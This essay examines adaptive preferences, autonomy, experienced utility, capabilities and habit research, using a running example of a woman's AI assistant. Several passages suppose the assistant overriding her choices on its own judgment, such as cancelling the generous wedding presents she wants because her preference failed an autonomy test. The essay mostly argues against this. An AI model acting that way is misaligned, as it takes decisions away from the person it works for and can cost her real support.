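The philosopher Harry Frankfurt asked in 1971 whether a person wants to have the desire she acts on. For example, one addict may hate his craving, while another is glad of it and would renew it if it faded. Frankfurt was writing about free will, but later writers adopted his idea as a model of autonomy, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* point out.

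Marta's assistant can apply this test by asking whether she is glad to have the preference. If she is glad to look forward to the same coffee every morning, that preference passes, whatever the shop used to stock. If she likes being someone who gives generously at weddings, her preference for generous presents passes too. It fails if she wishes she cared less about what the neighbours think. The assistant still wouldn't be entitled to cancel the next present, because Marta has to live among those neighbours, but it might offer to help her find something cheaper.

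The American philosopher John Christman thought that such a test must also look at the past. In *Autonomy and Personal History* (1991), he starts from the fact that nobody is self-made and asks which influences leave a person's desires her own. His first condition, which Mele quotes in *History and Personal Autonomy*, is that the person did not resist the desire's development when she attended to that process, or would not have resisted if she had attended to it. He also requires that nothing prevented her from reflecting, and that her reflection be minimally rational and free of self-deception.

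To apply this test, the assistant would tell Marta how her preference arose and ask whether she would have resisted that process. She might not mind the story of the half-empty shop. But suppose the shopkeeper had told her that other coffees would damage her heart, because he wanted to sell his own stock. She would have resisted that, so the preference fails the test, even if she now loves the taste. Her preference for giving generous presents could also fail, if her mother taught it by humiliating her over a cheap one. Yet Marta may now value generosity for good reasons, just as someone can love playing the piano and hate the way she learned it. It would be odd to ignore either preference because it was badly taught.

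Christman's theory later came to centre on whether the person feels alienated from the desire, as Quante (2012) explains in *Autonomous by default*. This suits the pianist better, since she can condemn her teacher without feeling alienated from her love of music. But in *Autonomy, Self-Knowledge, and Liberal Legitimacy*, Christman notes that requiring self-reflection seems to assume more self-knowledge than most people can achieve. Few people could say how they came to like a coffee fifteen years ago. Many of the preferences that worried Mill and Nussbaum may also pass the test. Christman (2025) doubts that the victims of oppression whom philosophers typically imagine live under conditions that prevent reflection altogether. If they can reflect and still accept their lot, their preferences pass the test.

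A third kind of test is whether the person would have the preference if she had formed it with a decent range of alternatives, enough money to use them, and the freedom to refuse without a severe penalty. Marta's preference for her coffee fails, since she formed it when she had one brand and little money. But the test is easy to repeat now that she has a full shelf to choose from, and she has tried five other brands. For the presents, the agent has to find out what would happen if Marta gave less. She is free enough if the neighbours would merely gossip, but not if they would stop helping her when her roof leaks.

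It is hard to say how many options are enough. Elster suggests that people who had spent every second year of their childhood in the countryside would choose better between town and country, but would have less substance as persons. People may also narrow their own options, as when a couple marry partly to make it harder to leave each other on a whim. In that case, their preference produced the restriction.

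Philosophers also disagree about how bad social conditions affect autonomy. Baumann (2008), in *Reconsidering Relational Autonomy*, distinguishes theories on which social conditions help cause autonomy from theories on which they are part of it. On a causal theory, the threat of losing her neighbours' help is a warning sign, but Marta may still have thought the matter through well. On the other kind of theory, she may lack autonomy because of her position alone, however clearly she thinks. An agent who believed this could end up distrusting everyone who is poor or powerless.

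### Sensible preferences in bad circumstances

The philosopher Donald Bruckner argues that many adaptive preferences are fully rational. People can't pursue everything, and it often makes sense to care more about what is within reach. Suppose a woman fails to get into medical school, becomes a nurse, and comes to prefer nursing. She might never have preferred it if she had been admitted, but that hardly shows she should now be unhappy as a nurse. Jacobs surveys economic models of similar behaviour, in which a person changes her tastes until the extra satisfaction no longer outweighs the psychological burden of changing further. Jacobs thinks it unrealistic that anyone does this freely and consciously, but unconscious processes may have similar effects.

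Bruckner separates good adaptive preferences from bad ones by whether the person endorses them on reflection. If the nurse endorses hers, it deserves the same respect as any other preference. His test resembles Frankfurt's, and the fox's preference passes it too if he thinks honestly about the grapes and still doesn't want them.

A defender of Elster could look for a fault in the fox's reasoning instead of in the origin of his preference. *The Irrationality of Adaptive Preferences* does this in reply to Dale Dorsey, who is sceptical of the whole category. On its account, some people change what the reasons behind their new preference mean. For example, a clerk who wanted a "responsible" job might fail to get promoted and then decide that a responsible job is one that lets him collect his children at five. The nurse need not have done this, because she can admit that doctors earn more and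 make bigger decisions and still like nursing better.

Serene Khader, who has written a book on adaptive preferences and women's empowerment, accepts that the idea has some use but warns against applying it too freely. Aid workers and officials may see a woman comply with a harmful custom and conclude that she can no longer judge her own interests. Often she is making a sensible trade-off. A woman who eats last may know that she is hungry but also that she would lose her family's support if she quarrelled. If an outsider dismisses her preference, she goes without the food and also loses her say in decisions about her life.

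Marta may be making a milder bargain of this kind. If spending a month's wages on a wedding present keeps twenty families willing to help her, the present could be the best insurance available in her village. The options test identifies a real problem here, which is her lack of other insurance. An assistant that stopped sending presents because her preference had failed the test would lose her the families' goodwill without giving her anything to replace it.

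*Disability, rationality, and justice* distinguishes preferences that are unreliable guides to a person's own well-being from those that are unreliable guides to what justice requires, and counts only the first kind as irrational. Suppose a man who uses a wheelchair has stopped wanting to visit a museum that has only stairs. His friends can plan a day out around what he now enjoys without thinking him irrational, but the museum can't cite his lack of interest as a reason not to build a ramp.

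He might even say he wants the ramp but still doesn't want to visit. Costella (2023) argues in *Adaptive Preferences, Self-expression and Preference-based Freedom Rankings* that people's all-things-considered preferences retain information about whether having an option matters to their self-expression. If so, an agent can learn something by asking a person what she would like to be able to do, as well as what she would like to do.

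### Who formed the judge?

Frankfurt, Christman and Bruckner all rely on the person to judge her own preferences, but her upbringing also formed the values she judges them by. Marta endorses her wedding presents because she values generosity, and she values generosity because the village taught her to. If the agent asks whether she endorses that value, her answer will rest on other values she learned there. Hyun (1999), in *Individual Autonomy and Authenticity*, argues that appealing to higher-level desires can never guarantee autonomy, since indoctrination may have produced those desires too. Hyun would instead require values with a causal history free of influences such as coercion and manipulation. This removes the need to appeal to ever higher desires, but someone still has to decide which parts of an ordinary childhood count as manipulation.

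It may be enough that Marta can revise her standpoint. Nobody can examine all her values at once, but Marta can question generosity in light of fairness, and fairness in light of something else. This avoids the regress because it depends on what she can do now and doesn't require her values to have a pure source. People sometimes do revise their standpoint, as the women in Andhra Pradesh did when they began to question things they had put up with for years.

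Revisability isn't a perfect test, though. A parent may be unable to stop loving her child, and nobody would discount her love for that reason. The agent also has to apply the test to the particular preference at issue, because someone from a strict sect may happily reconsider her taste in coffee but be unable to question the sect's leader. And the agent can see that Marta has never given a smaller present, but not whether she could. It could at least look for signs, such as whether she has dropped other customs she grew up with, or knows anyone who gives less and still gets along.

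Judging a preference by whether its holder can revise it also gives less weight to its history, perhaps too little. In *Autonomous Agents* (1995), Alfred Mele imagines a dean who wants one of his philosophers, Beth, to work as hard as her colleague Ann. He has Beth brainwashed overnight, and she wakes up with Ann's values. Suppose she can now revise them as easily as Ann can. If only revisability mattered, Beth's new devotion to work would count as fully hers from the first morning. That seems wrong, because the brainwashers overrode the values she already had.

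This suggests that a preference's origin matters in a more limited way. Someone who creates a preference by bypassing a person's existing judgment wrongs her and has no right to rely on that preference. Ordinary upbringing is different because a small child has no settled judgment to bypass, but it should leave her able to question later what she learned. The upbringing that Mill described fails this standard if it left women unable to question their submission. Marta's upbringing probably meets it, since most people who learn to give wedding presents can imagine giving smaller ones.

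On this account, the assistant has no reason to treat Marta's coffee differently from Anna's, because nobody overrode Marta's judgment and she can change brands tomorrow. The origin of her preference matters more if an official once allowed only one coffee into the village. The official can't defend that policy by saying that Marta likes the coffee, just as the fox's opinion of the grapes can't justify keeping the fox away from them.

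## The view that welfare should be judged by experience or capability

The official who allowed only one coffee into Marta's village could judge how the policy affected her life without relying on her preferences. He could measure how her life feels to her, or look at what she is able to do and be. An assistant without instructions could also use either measure to choose whatever would do Marta the most good.

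### Decision utility and experienced utility

In 1997 the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, Peter Wakker and Rakesh Sarin separated two meanings of "utility". Decision utility is the weight a person gives an option when she chooses, which an observer infers from her choices. Experienced utility is how good or bad the result feels while she lives through it. Jeremy Bentham, the founder of utilitarianism, used the word in this second sense. On their account, an observer could in principle record the feeling from moment to moment and add it up over time.

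What people want often differs from what they will enjoy, because they adapt to what they have and don't foresee that they will. Suppose Marta's old phone gives her 5 points of enjoyment a week. A new one gives her 8 in the first week, but the 3 extra points halve every week as she gets used to it. Over a year, the extra enjoyment adds up to about 6 points. If she imagines that every week will feel like the first, she expects 156. She would then work overtime that lowers her enjoyment by 20 points to pay for the phone, and would end up about 14 points worse off. The same mistake can also keep her from making changes. She may dread losing her usual coffee even though she would enjoy another just as much within a month.

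Memory can also mislead people. In a 1993 experiment by Kahneman and three colleagues, volunteers held one hand in painfully cold water for 60 seconds. They held the other hand in equally cold water for 60 seconds, then kept it there for another 30 while the water warmed by about one degree, which still hurt, but less. When they had to choose one trial to repeat, about two thirds chose the longer one. If pain adds up over time, they chose more pain. A defender of preferences can say that it is reasonable to care how an episode ends, but most volunteers would probably have refused the extra 30 seconds if offered them separately.

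### What a person is able to do and be

Amartya Sen and Martha Nussbaum developed the capability approach partly in response to people who had grown used to deprivation. Sen calls the things a person does or is, such as being well nourished or taking part in village life, her functionings. He put the idea formally in 1985. If *x* is the goods a person has, *c*(*x*) the useful characteristics of those goods, and *f* one of the ways she can use them, then her functionings are

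*b = f(c(x))*.

Her capability is the set of every *b* she could reach, given the goods she can get and the ways she can use them. A bicycle can take Marta to town, but it is no use to a neighbour with a bad knee, so it adds only to her capability. Sen also compares a person who is fasting with one who has no food. They may be equally undernourished, but only the person who is fasting has the option of eating.

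Defenders of the capability measure think habituation can't distort it, because it records what a person can do rather than how she feels about it. Someone who can't read still can't after she stops wanting to, and a doctor can find that a widow is ill even if she reports good health. Habit can reduce a person's capability, for example when she loses a skill she no longer uses, but then the measure correctly records the loss.

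The capability approach deals well with custom. Sen often refers to Adam Smith's remark that a labourer of his day would have been ashamed to appear in public without a linen shirt. People everywhere may value appearing in public without shame, but local custom determines what they need to do so. In Marta's village, attending a wedding without shame requires a present that costs a month's wages. Her assistant can treat this expense as the price of something valuable, and an official can count it as a burden on poorer families. Neither has to decide whether Marta's wish to be generous is really her own.

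Judging a habit by experience can lead to a different conclusion from judging it by capability. Marta's savings add to her capability even if she never spends them, because she could use them to retrain or move away. They may add very little to her enjoyment, unless having them makes her worry less.

### Scitovsky on comfort and stimulation

The economist Tibor Scitovsky tried to explain why people often fail to choose what they would enjoy. In a foreword to a collection on economics and human welfare, he complained that economists had come to rely almost exclusively on revealed preference. He thought the theory they built on it left out many sources of welfare. He had already offered an alternative in *The Joyless Economy* (1976).

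Tibor Scitovsky was puzzled by surveys in which people rated their own happiness. People with higher incomes than their neighbours tended to be happier, but ratings hardly rose when everyone's income did. Álvarez Cantalapiedra (2014), in *Necesidades, satisfacciones y bienestar social en Tibor Scitovsky*, quotes his four explanations: people enjoy status, they enjoy their work, they enjoy novelty, and they become addicted to what they have. Scitovsky admitted he couldn't say how much each one mattered.

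Economists' usual picture of wants resembled an older psychological theory that people act to remove disturbances such as hunger or cold. *Towards an alternative paradigm of consumer behaviour* (Di Giovinazzo 2010) explains that Scitovsky thought this picture was incomplete, because people also act when they have too little stimulation. He relied on the psychologist Daniel Berlyne, who studied arousal, the brain's general level of excitement. Arousal ranges from coma to frenzy, and Berlyne held that people find a moderate level most pleasant.

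Scitovsky then distinguished comfort, which depends on the level of arousal, from pleasure, which comes from changes in it. Suppose arousal runs from 0 to 10 and Marta feels best at 5. When she comes in from a freezing street, her arousal is at 8, and it falls to 5 as she warms up. She feels pleasure while it is falling and comfort once it has settled. If she is bored at 2 and a good film raises her to 5, the rise is pleasant too. But if central heating, snacks and a soft chair kept her at 5 all day, she would be perfectly comfortable and feel no pleasure, because her arousal would never move towards its best level. If her comforts removed nearly everything that stimulated her, her arousal would fall towards 2 and she would be bored again. Beyond a certain point, a person can have more pleasure only by giving up some comfort.

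An experiment that Woodburn Heron described in 1957 shows how unpleasant too little stimulation can be. Volunteers lay on a bed in a quiet cubicle, wearing goggles that blurred their sight and cuffs that dulled their touch. They were fed but had nothing to do, and they soon became restless and found it hard to think. This is good evidence that people need stimulation, but it doesn't show that ordinary life in a comfortable house has a similar effect. Psychologists came to think that arousal has more than one dimension, so nobody should take a single scale from 0 to 10 too literally.

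Scitovsky's argument about consumers does not need such a scale. Suppose Marta used to walk to the next village and now drives. For a few weeks the car is a relief. After a year it gives her little enjoyment, but she keeps driving because walking would now feel like a hardship. Scitovsky thought that by the time people notice the harm done by too much comfort, the comfort has become a habit that is hard to break.

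Stimulation is harder to enjoy at first than comfort. A person can enjoy a warm room without any training, but chess is dull until she has learned to see what is happening on the board. Scitovsky held that people enjoy new things most when they are mixed with something familiar, so a person needs some knowledge to enjoy them. *The Joyless Economy*, a review of the book in Reason, quotes the phrase "the consumption of novelty is skilled consumption". A tired person with an hour to spare is therefore more likely to turn on the television.

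The review objects that if skilled consumption is so enjoyable, rational people should learn it for their own sake. Stigler and Becker, with their "music capital", would agree. But a listener would have to know in advance how much she would enjoy music once she understood it. Someone who has never understood any music can hardly know this, though she already knows how pleasant it is to sit down.

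### From comfort to doubts about consumer sovereignty

Scitovsky gave a similar explanation of what producers do. As HET Website's *Tibor de Scitovsky, 1910-2002* summarises it, consumers who haven't learned to judge quality leave it to producers, who tend to aim for comfort and for whatever suits mass production. Together with his psychology, this gives an argument against consumer sovereignty:

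1. Comfort takes no skill to enjoy and hurts to give up, while stimulation takes effort to learn.
2. So people tend to buy more comfort, and less stimulation, than would satisfy them best.
3. Producers respond to what people buy, and can make standard comforts cheaply.
4. People then get little practice in enjoying anything else, and go on buying comfort.

If this is right, an economy can respond perfectly to consumers' purchases and still serve them badly, even if no advertiser deceives anyone.

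The second step needs the most evidence. According to the review in *Reason*, Scitovsky reported that Americans took fewer vacations than people in every European country except Portugal, bought fewer flowers, and spent 50 percent more of their free time alone. These figures show that Americans lived differently, but they may have enjoyed their lives just as much. He also cites a survey in which people said they watched television because they didn't know how else to use their time. This is better evidence, since the viewers themselves seem dissatisfied.

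Scitovsky's own tastes may also have influenced the argument. The economist Kenneth Arrow said the book criticised bourgeois society from an aristocratic point of view. Scitovsky recalls in his memoirs, quoted in *The Cultural and Aesthetic Roots of The Joyless Economy* (Di Giovinazzo, 2022), that during summers on his family's country estate he never saw anyone reading and the adults were too bored to enjoy being lazy. That fits his claim that comfortable people can be miserable, but it comes from someone who grew up among art collectors and thought more people should enjoy art.

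### Wants that fill up and wants that people learn

Witt (2016), in *The evolution of consumption and its welfare effects*, explains how consumption changes as people grow richer. Some needs are quickly satisfied. Food fell from 42.5 percent of American household budgets in 1901 to 13.1 percent in 2002, while real income per person rose sixfold. Real spending on food still rose 46 percent, partly because food also serves other needs. Someone who has had enough calories may still pay for an exotic meal because it is interesting.

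Other needs are much harder to satisfy. People get used to stimulation and look for something stronger, and they compare their status with that of others who are also spending more. Spending on entertainment rose from $54 to $828 a year (in 2002 prices) over the same period.

People also learn new wants. If Marta always eats a certain biscuit when she meets her friends, she may come to want the biscuit when she is alone. Witt calls this an acquired want. Sellers encourage such learning by linking new products with things that people already enjoy. His account implies that extra spending affects welfare differently depending on its purpose:

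| Purpose of the spending | What happens as it grows | Effect on welfare |
|---|---|---|
| Food, clothing, shelter | The need fills up | A gain until the need is full |
| Status | Others spend more too | No gain on average |
| Stimulation | People get used to it | A gain that largely fades |
| Newly learned wants | People keep learning more of them | A gain by the later tastes, a loss by the earlier ones |

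The last row shows the measuring rod problem again, this time with new products. Before Marta has learned to want a smartphone, she would rather spend €600 on a trip than on a phone. Two years later she has learned to want one and would give up the trip for it. Witt thinks that utilitarian ethics offers no way to choose between her earlier and later preferences as the standard. He suggests that people might commit themselves to their earlier preferences and control what they learn to want. He also asks whether we can ignore how much of consumption consists of goods that people wouldn't miss if they had never learned to want them.

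But the novels in Hayek's example are also goods of this kind, and holding strictly to earlier tastes would rule out the skilled pleasures that Scitovsky recommends.

The two economists also seem to disagree about how long stimulation satisfies. Witt expects people to need stronger stimuli, which usually cost more. Becchetti and Lubicz, in *Scitovsky Was Right…and There Is More*, write that the effect of stimulating goods is fairly permanent and that people adapt to them less than to comforts. Both may be right, but about different activities. Someone who wants more excitement from her television has to buy a larger one, while a chess player who has become too good for one opponent can find another and use the same board.

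### Does experience give a fixed measure?

Habit changes what people enjoy as well as what they want, so a standard based on experience may seem to shift with habit too. A defender can reply that the unit of measurement is still enjoyment, even when its sources change. An assistant could compare Marta's total enjoyment with coffee A and with coffee B, without deciding whether to trust her tastes from before the switch or after it.

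The reply depends on Marta's ratings meaning the same thing throughout. If she rates her life at 7 when she is poor and again at 7 when she is rich, she may have adapted to her wealth, or she may now expect more before she will call a life an 8. Surveys in which reported happiness stays flat could reflect either. Asking people how they feel at particular moments, as Kahneman proposed, reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. People don't have to judge their whole lives, but they may still come to describe a moment differently.

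Even a perfect scale of experience would not answer Elster's objection about tranquillisers. Capability is the better measure here, because a sedated person can do less. But it doesn't capture suffering well. If two people have the same options and one is depressed, it would be strange to say that they are doing equally well. A sensible official would want to know about both experience and capability.

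### Who decides what belongs on the list?

Anyone who measures capability also has to decide which capabilities matter, since being able to see a doctor is more important than having forty kinds of coffee to choose from. The person who decides may simply list the customs of their own class. Nussbaum proposes ten central capabilities, including bodily health, practical reason, affiliation and play, and keeps them general so that people can specify them in different ways. Sen has declined to draw up a fixed list and prefers to leave the choice to public discussion.

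Critics helped correct Scitovsky's account of what people need. The Wilson Quarterly's *What Do Consumers Really Want?* reports that Albert Hirschman, another economist, faulted him for ignoring politics and public life as sources of stimulation, and Scitovsky agreed. He also came to think that he had neglected the poor, whose boredom he now called as extreme a deprivation as starvation, and that work was the main remedy for boredom for most people. Scitovsky had studied human satisfaction for years, so these omissions are a reason to distrust any single author's list of needs, but his revisions show that criticism can improve such a list.

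The philosopher John Rawls gave another reason to think that officials can't avoid the problem. In a passage that Boston University's *Human Well-Being and Economic Goals* quotes, he argued that economic arrangements affect what people will later want and what kind of people they will become, so choosing those arrangements involves "some view of human good". An official who refuses to write a list and relies on people's present wants still helps decide what their children will want. This is a strong reply for someone designing schools, but a weaker one for Marta's assistant, which can ask her what belongs on her list.

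### The charge of paternalism

An agent allowed to judge Marta's life by her enjoyment or her abilities may conclude that she wants the wrong things. Jeffrey Friedman and Adam McCabe, quoted in The Wilson Quarterly, saw paternalistic implications in Scitovsky's work. They argued that if freedom is valuable enough in itself, it is hard to see why evidence that freedom makes people unhappy should concern us. They did not welcome this conclusion, because it makes any inquiry into how people should live look suspect.

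Sen denied that Scitovsky's book was paternalistic in spirit. He argued that people neglect stimulation without having examined the alternatives and decided that they prefer comfort. If they had, Scitovsky would have found it harder to press stimulation on them. In *Rationality, Joy and Freedom* (1996), Sen accordingly interprets him as recasting rationality as critical self-reflection. This reading makes Scitovsky's view less threatening, but also brings it closer to the view that only corrected preferences count, since Marta's own considered judgment would then decide the matter.

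Defenders who want to keep preferences out of the standard need a different reply. They can say, much as Harsanyi did about the alcoholic, that knowing what is good for someone doesn't entitle an agent to impose it. Capability theorists can add that they want to give people options and let them choose which to use, so the person who is fasting may go on fasting.

This reply covers advice and new opportunities well, but some of Scitovsky's proposals go further. He wanted larger subsidies for the arts and compulsory liberal arts courses in schools. The courses are easier to defend, because a school has to teach children something, and they can't yet know what they would enjoy. The subsidies make adults who prefer television pay for concerts. A government could justify that if the concerts benefited people who didn't attend, and Scitovsky did think that stimulation, unlike comfort, often benefits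 others. But the government would then be taxing people for the good of others, which needs a different defence from the claim that they would enjoy concerts if they tried them.

Suppose Marta belongs to a chess club for two years and, at the time, rates her evenings there as more enjoyable than any others. She then decides to stay at home and watch television instead. Sen's reply no longer applies, because she has tried both and thought about it. If her ratings are accurate, someone who judges welfare by experience must say she has chosen the less enjoyable evenings. Her assistant may show her the ratings and ask whether she is sure, but if she is, it should cancel her membership.

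## Whether a habitual choice expresses a preference

Marta tried both chess and television before deciding to give up chess, but she may not be deciding anything when she takes her usual coffee off the shelf while thinking about the bus. If she would take that coffee whether or not she wanted it, the purchase is weak evidence on all five views. It would hardly count as a choice that the assistant must respect, and it wouldn't reveal the tastes from which von Weizsäcker builds his ranking, what she would want on reflection, or what she enjoys. But fifteen years of drinking the same coffee may have given her a real liking for it. In that case the purchase is good evidence on most of the views, though people who care about a preference's origin might still hesitate to rely on it.

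It is also possible that Marta has never tried a coffee she would like better, or that she buys more coffee than she thinks she should because she can't resist it. Her purchase records could look the same whether she buys automatically, hasn't tried the alternatives, has acquired a taste for the coffee or lacks self-control. To tell these explanations apart, an observer has to see what happens when something changes.

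### Does the action still have a goal?

Psychologists call an action goal-directed if the person or animal does it for the sake of its result, and would do it less if the result lost its appeal. A habit in their sense carries on regardless. They usually distinguish the two with an outcome-devaluation test:

1. An animal learns to press a lever for food.
2. Away from the lever, the experimenter makes the food less attractive, for example by letting the animal eat its fill or by pairing the food with a toxin.
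3. The animal gets the lever back, but pressing it no longer produces any food.

If the animal presses less than it otherwise would, it was pressing to get the food, but if it presses just as much, the food's present value isn't what drives it. *Expected Value of Control and the Motivational Control of Habitual Action* explains that the last step leaves out the food so that the animal can't learn afresh what pressing now brings. Hunger can also confuse the result, since a full animal may press less for any food. In *Goal-directed actions and habits in head-fixed mice*, researchers therefore tested each mouse twice, once after 45 minutes of drinking the flavour it had earned in training and once after 45 minutes with a different flavour.

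Adams was the first to find that the amount of training matters, according to *Speed/Accuracy Trade-Off between the Habitual and the Goal-Directed Processes*. After moderate training, animals responded less once the food had lost its value, but after extensive training they kept responding. This seems to fit Marta's 180 bags of coffee. But in many other experiments, animals' actions stayed goal-directed even after long training.

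The evidence from people is weaker still. In 2009, Tricomi and colleagues taught volunteers to press keys for two snacks, then had them eat one of the snacks until they were tired of it. Volunteers with one day of training pressed less for that snack, while those with three days went on pressing. But *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* (de Wit, Kindt and colleagues, 2018) reported five failed attempts to produce habits in people experimentally, and two other teams also failed to reproduce Tricomi's result. Another test reverses the rule, so that responding prevents the reward. *The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans* (Molinero, Martínez-López and colleagues, 2025) reported that this test did not detect habits either.

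In the two other teams' experiments, many volunteers kept pressing for the supposedly unwanted snack after only one day of training. Both teams concluded that the task creates habits very quickly. In *The evaluation of devaluation*, Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026) offer a simpler explanation: these volunteers still wanted the snack, because they didn't have to eat it immediately and could save it for later.

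To test this, Vázquez-Millán and colleagues used money instead of food. One of two outcomes that had been worth money during training later meant a loss. Among the 107 students in their main analysis, three days of training produced no more habitual responding than one day, and most students adjusted their behaviour to the new values. Those who didn't adjust were more likely to have misunderstood the instructions about the change.

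Marta's assistant could make the same mistake as the experimenters. If it reads that the roaster has switched to cheaper beans and sees that she keeps buying the coffee, it may conclude that she buys it out of habit. But perhaps she can't taste the difference, or likes the new beans just as well. Her purchases would suggest a habit only if the coffee had become worse by her own standards.

These failures don't show that people have no automatic habits. A few days in a laboratory differ greatly from fifteen years of shopping, and volunteers with time to think may be able to suppress a habit. Vázquez-Millán and colleagues describe experiments in which people gave a trained response when they had to answer quickly, but chose according to their goals when they had longer. Marta might likewise grab the usual bag on her way to the bus, but compare the coffees on a quiet Saturday.

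### Eating popcorn that one doesn't like

Neal, Wood and colleagues (2011), in *The pull of the past*, studied a habit formed in ordinary life, eating popcorn at the cinema. They gave 98 people at a campus cinema a box of popcorn each and showed them 15 minutes of film trailers. Each box was randomly assigned to hold popcorn that was either an hour or seven days old. On a scale from 1 to 7, people rated the fresh popcorn 3.5 on average and the stale popcorn 2.6. Those who often ate popcorn at the cinema rated both kinds much as everyone else did.

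But people with weak popcorn habits ate less when the popcorn was stale, by about 30 percent of a box. People with strong habits ate about 63 percent of the box, with no significant difference between stale and fresh.

The setting also mattered. When the researchers gave popcorn to 60 other people watching music videos in a meeting room, even those with strong cinema habits ate only about half as much stale popcorn as fresh. In a second experiment, with 89 people in the cinema, some had to eat with the hand they didn't normally use. As in the earlier cinema test, habitual eaters who used their usual hand ate about as much stale popcorn as fresh. Those who used the other hand ate less stale popcorn than fresh, by about 13 percent of a box, although this difference fell just short of statistical significance.

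Of the four studies discussed here, this one gives the most direct evidence that habitual choices can be automatic. Familiar surroundings and a familiar movement kept people eating popcorn they disliked. Frequent eaters liked it no more than other people did, so there is no sign that repetition had given them a taste for it.

These results suggest that staleness had less effect on people with strong habits than on others, but they don't establish that it had no effect. In the first experiment, people with strong habits ate an estimated 10 percent of a box less when the popcorn was stale. With so few participants, the true difference could have been zero or more than twice as large. The researchers also gave everyone a box, so the experiments show how much people eat once they have popcorn, not whether they would have bought it.

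If Marta's habit is of this kind, it may depend on the shop. She takes the bag because her usual route brings her to that shelf. An assistant that orders the same coffee online would repeat the purchase without the shelf that prompted it, and without knowing whether she wants the coffee.

### Routes that commuters had never tried

A person can also repeat a choice because she doesn't know of a better one, even if she pays attention every time. Observers usually can't tell whether this is the reason, because people who never try the alternatives leave no evidence of how much they would have liked them. A strike on the London Underground on 5 and 6 February 2014 provided some of this evidence. It closed 171 of the network's 270 stations for at least part of the time, and many commuters had to find another way to work.

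Larcom, Rauch and Willems (2015), in *The Benefits of Forced Experimentation*, used travel-card records to follow 18,113 regular morning commuters before, during and after a London Underground strike. Of these, 6,946 had made exactly the same journey on all ten working days before the strike. Some of this group departed from their usual journey during the strike, and others kept to it. On the last working day of the records, a week after normal service resumed, the share no longer making their old journey was 5.4 percentage points higher among those who had departed from it than among those who had kept to it.

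These commuters could have gone back to their old route and didn't, which suggests they preferred the new one. Two days is a short time to form a new habit, and many people went on experimenting after the strike. One commuter had always travelled from Sydenham to Canary Wharf. During the strike this person tried starting from Elverson Road, then alternated between the two stations for a while, and settled on Elverson Road.

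The 5.4-point difference may partly exist because commuters who changed their journey during the strike were more flexible to begin with. The researchers also compared commuters by whether the strike had closed their usual first or last station, something the commuters couldn't choose. That difference was only 2.6 points, but this is probably too low, because commuters were counted as unaffected if the strike closed only the station where they changed trains.

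Poor information seems to explain much of the switching. The Underground map distorts distances. Covent Garden and Leicester Square, for instance, are only 260 metres apart, but many people take the train between them. Larcom and colleagues generally found more switching among affected commuters where the map was more distorted.

If the commuters knew that better routes might exist, not looking for one was sensible only if each of them would have had to be paid more than about £380 to try another route for one day. Larcom and colleagues put that value on the average saving, which was only about 20 seconds on a 32-minute journey but came twice a day and was assumed to last four years. The average includes affected commuters who went back to their old route as well as those who found a better one.

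Forty seconds a day over four years of weekdays comes to about eleven and a half hours, so that calculation values time at about £33 an hour, which is high. Even at a third of that rate, the saving would be worth more than £120, a lot for one day's experiment. In the published version, Larcom, Rauch and Willems (2017) conclude more cautiously that search costs alone are unlikely to explain the behaviour.

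For a minority of commuters, the old route was only the best one they had tried. Most of the others went back to their old routes after the strike, which is some evidence that those routes suited them. The evidence is not very strong, because they had tried only an alternative or two, on crowded trains, and more of them might have switched after a calmer trial.

If Marta's shop ran out of her coffee for a week, the shortage would test her habit as the strike did, on a smaller scale. If she bought another brand and stayed with it, she had probably been loyal for fifteen years because she hadn't tried the alternatives. If she went back, she would have chosen her usual coffee after at least one recent comparison. The assistant can ask whether she'd like a small bag of something else with her next order, without waiting for a shortage or pretending there is one.

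### Tastes that people take with them

In other cases, repetition seems to make people like what they have. American regions differ in which brands of everyday goods sell best. This could be because shops stock, price and advertise the brands differently from region to region, or because people in each region have come to prefer different ones. Sales figures alone aren't enough to distinguish these explanations.

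People who have moved make it possible to separate the influence of past experience from that of current surroundings. In *The Evolution of Brand Preferences*, Bronnenberg, Dube and Gentzkow (2012) combined records of people's purchases with information about where they had lived. Two people who now live in the same place face the same shelves, prices and advertisements. If they buy different brands in a way that matches where they used to live, their past must be affecting what they buy. Bronnenberg and colleagues found that such preferences last a long time and explain 40 percent of the variation in brands' market shares between places.

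Suppose brand A has 70 percent of coffee sales in the region Marta leaves and 30 percent in the one she moves to. If preferences explained 40 percent of that particular gap, a typical newcomer from her old region would choose A about 46 percent of the time. That is less often than before the move, because the new surroundings immediately change what newcomers buy, but still 16 percentage points more often than their new neighbours.

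Automatic responses alone have a harder time explaining such lasting differences. In the meeting room, even people with strong popcorn habits left much of the stale popcorn, while people who move to another region keep buying some of their old brands in unfamiliar shops. But the packaging is the same in the new region and may trigger the purchase. Newcomers may also never have tried the local brand their neighbours all buy. The study is therefore evidence that people acquire a preference for a brand, but not that they come to like the product itself more. Testing that would require seeing what they choose with the labels covered.

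If Marta likes her usual coffee best in a blind tasting, she probably has an acquired taste for it. If she likes it best only when she can see the label, the assistant still shouldn't dismiss her preference, since she may enjoy the coffee more because it reminds her of home. Someone who judges welfare by experience would count that enjoyment, and someone who judges by corrected preferences could accept it as long as she isn't paying extra for beans she wrongly thinks are better.

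An acquired taste is still poor evidence that a product is better than its rivals. Bronnenberg and colleagues estimate that brand preferences create large barriers for new firms. A brand may keep its customers mainly because they tried it first, as Marta did with her coffee when the village shop stocked nothing else. Switching may leave her worse off even if someone new to both coffees would do just as well with the new brand.

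### Use that people would rather have limited

A habit can also be something a person wants in the moment but would have limited if she had decided in advance. *Digital Addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2021) tests for this in people's phone use. About 2,000 American adults, recruited through Facebook and Instagram advertisements, agreed to let an app record the time they spent on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers.

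The researchers ran two experiments on the same volunteers. In one, they paid a randomly chosen group $2.50 for each hour they cut from their use over three weeks. In the other, they let a randomly chosen group set daily time limits on their apps, which they mostly couldn't override on the spot.

The payments reduced use by 56 minutes a day, or 39 percent. In the three weeks after the payments stopped, this group still used the apps 19 minutes a day less than people who hadn't been offered money, and 12 minutes less in the three weeks after that. This is habit formation in the economists' sense, but it doesn't show that the earlier use was a mistake. Perhaps people had lost the urge to check their phones or, like some of the London commuters, had found something they preferred. *Digital addiction* (2026), a policy brief by the same researchers, points out that habit formation doesn't necessarily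 make people worse off, because it can also reflect learning.

The time limits are better evidence of lapses in self-control. Nobody paid people to set them, but 78 percent set limits that constrained their phone use, and use fell by 22 minutes a day over twelve weeks. On average, people were willing to give up $4.20 to have the limits for three weeks, which someone content with the time she spent on her phone would have no reason to do.

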